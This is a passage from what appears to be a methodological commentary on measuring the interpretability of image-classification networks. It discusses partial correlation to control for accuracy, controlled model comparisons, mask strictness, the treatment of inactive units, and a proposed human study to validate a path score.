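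A partial correlation removes this effect, at least if the relationships are linear. If x is the usage rate, y the interpretability score and z the accuracy, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, and so on. Suppose the usage rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the automated score and −0.70 with accuracy. Using the observed −0.54 between accuracy and the automated score, the partial correlation would be 0.04. Almost nothing would remain of what had looked like a moderate relationship.

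Holding width fixed by design would be better. The 835 models include more than a dozen versions of ResNet-50 that have the same layers but were trained differently. If the usage rate followed the automated score among these, width couldn't be the reason. To test the effect of connections, one could compare the 34-layer networks that He and colleagues built with and without shortcuts, whose layers have the same widths. The version with shortcuts is more accurate, however. Stopping its training early would make the accuracies equal, but the automated score also changes during training, so one would need to compare the two networks at several stages.

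The masks would also have to be equally strict. The human study provides a useful precedent in how Zimmermann and colleagues generated synthetic images. Their algorithm has a setting that makes the images more varied, and its best value differs greatly between units. For each unit, they used an automated search to find the highest value at which the synthetic images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. A similar search could find the highest penalty weight at which each masked network still reproduces its original closely enough.

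They would also need a rule for inactive units. The automated study leaves out units whose activation is practically the same for every image. These make up more than 5% of the units in 22 of the models. If inactive units count towards the width, they lower the usage rate, as spare units do.

A good match with the single-unit task wouldn't validate the path score, which is about groups of units. To test the path score, one group of participants could look at images that activate the units on several concept paths and then predict which classes the network will confuse. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only ordinary photographs of the classes, because people can guess many confusions from appearance alone. The results would support the path score if, across many networks, the first group's advantage were larger for networks that the score ranks higher.
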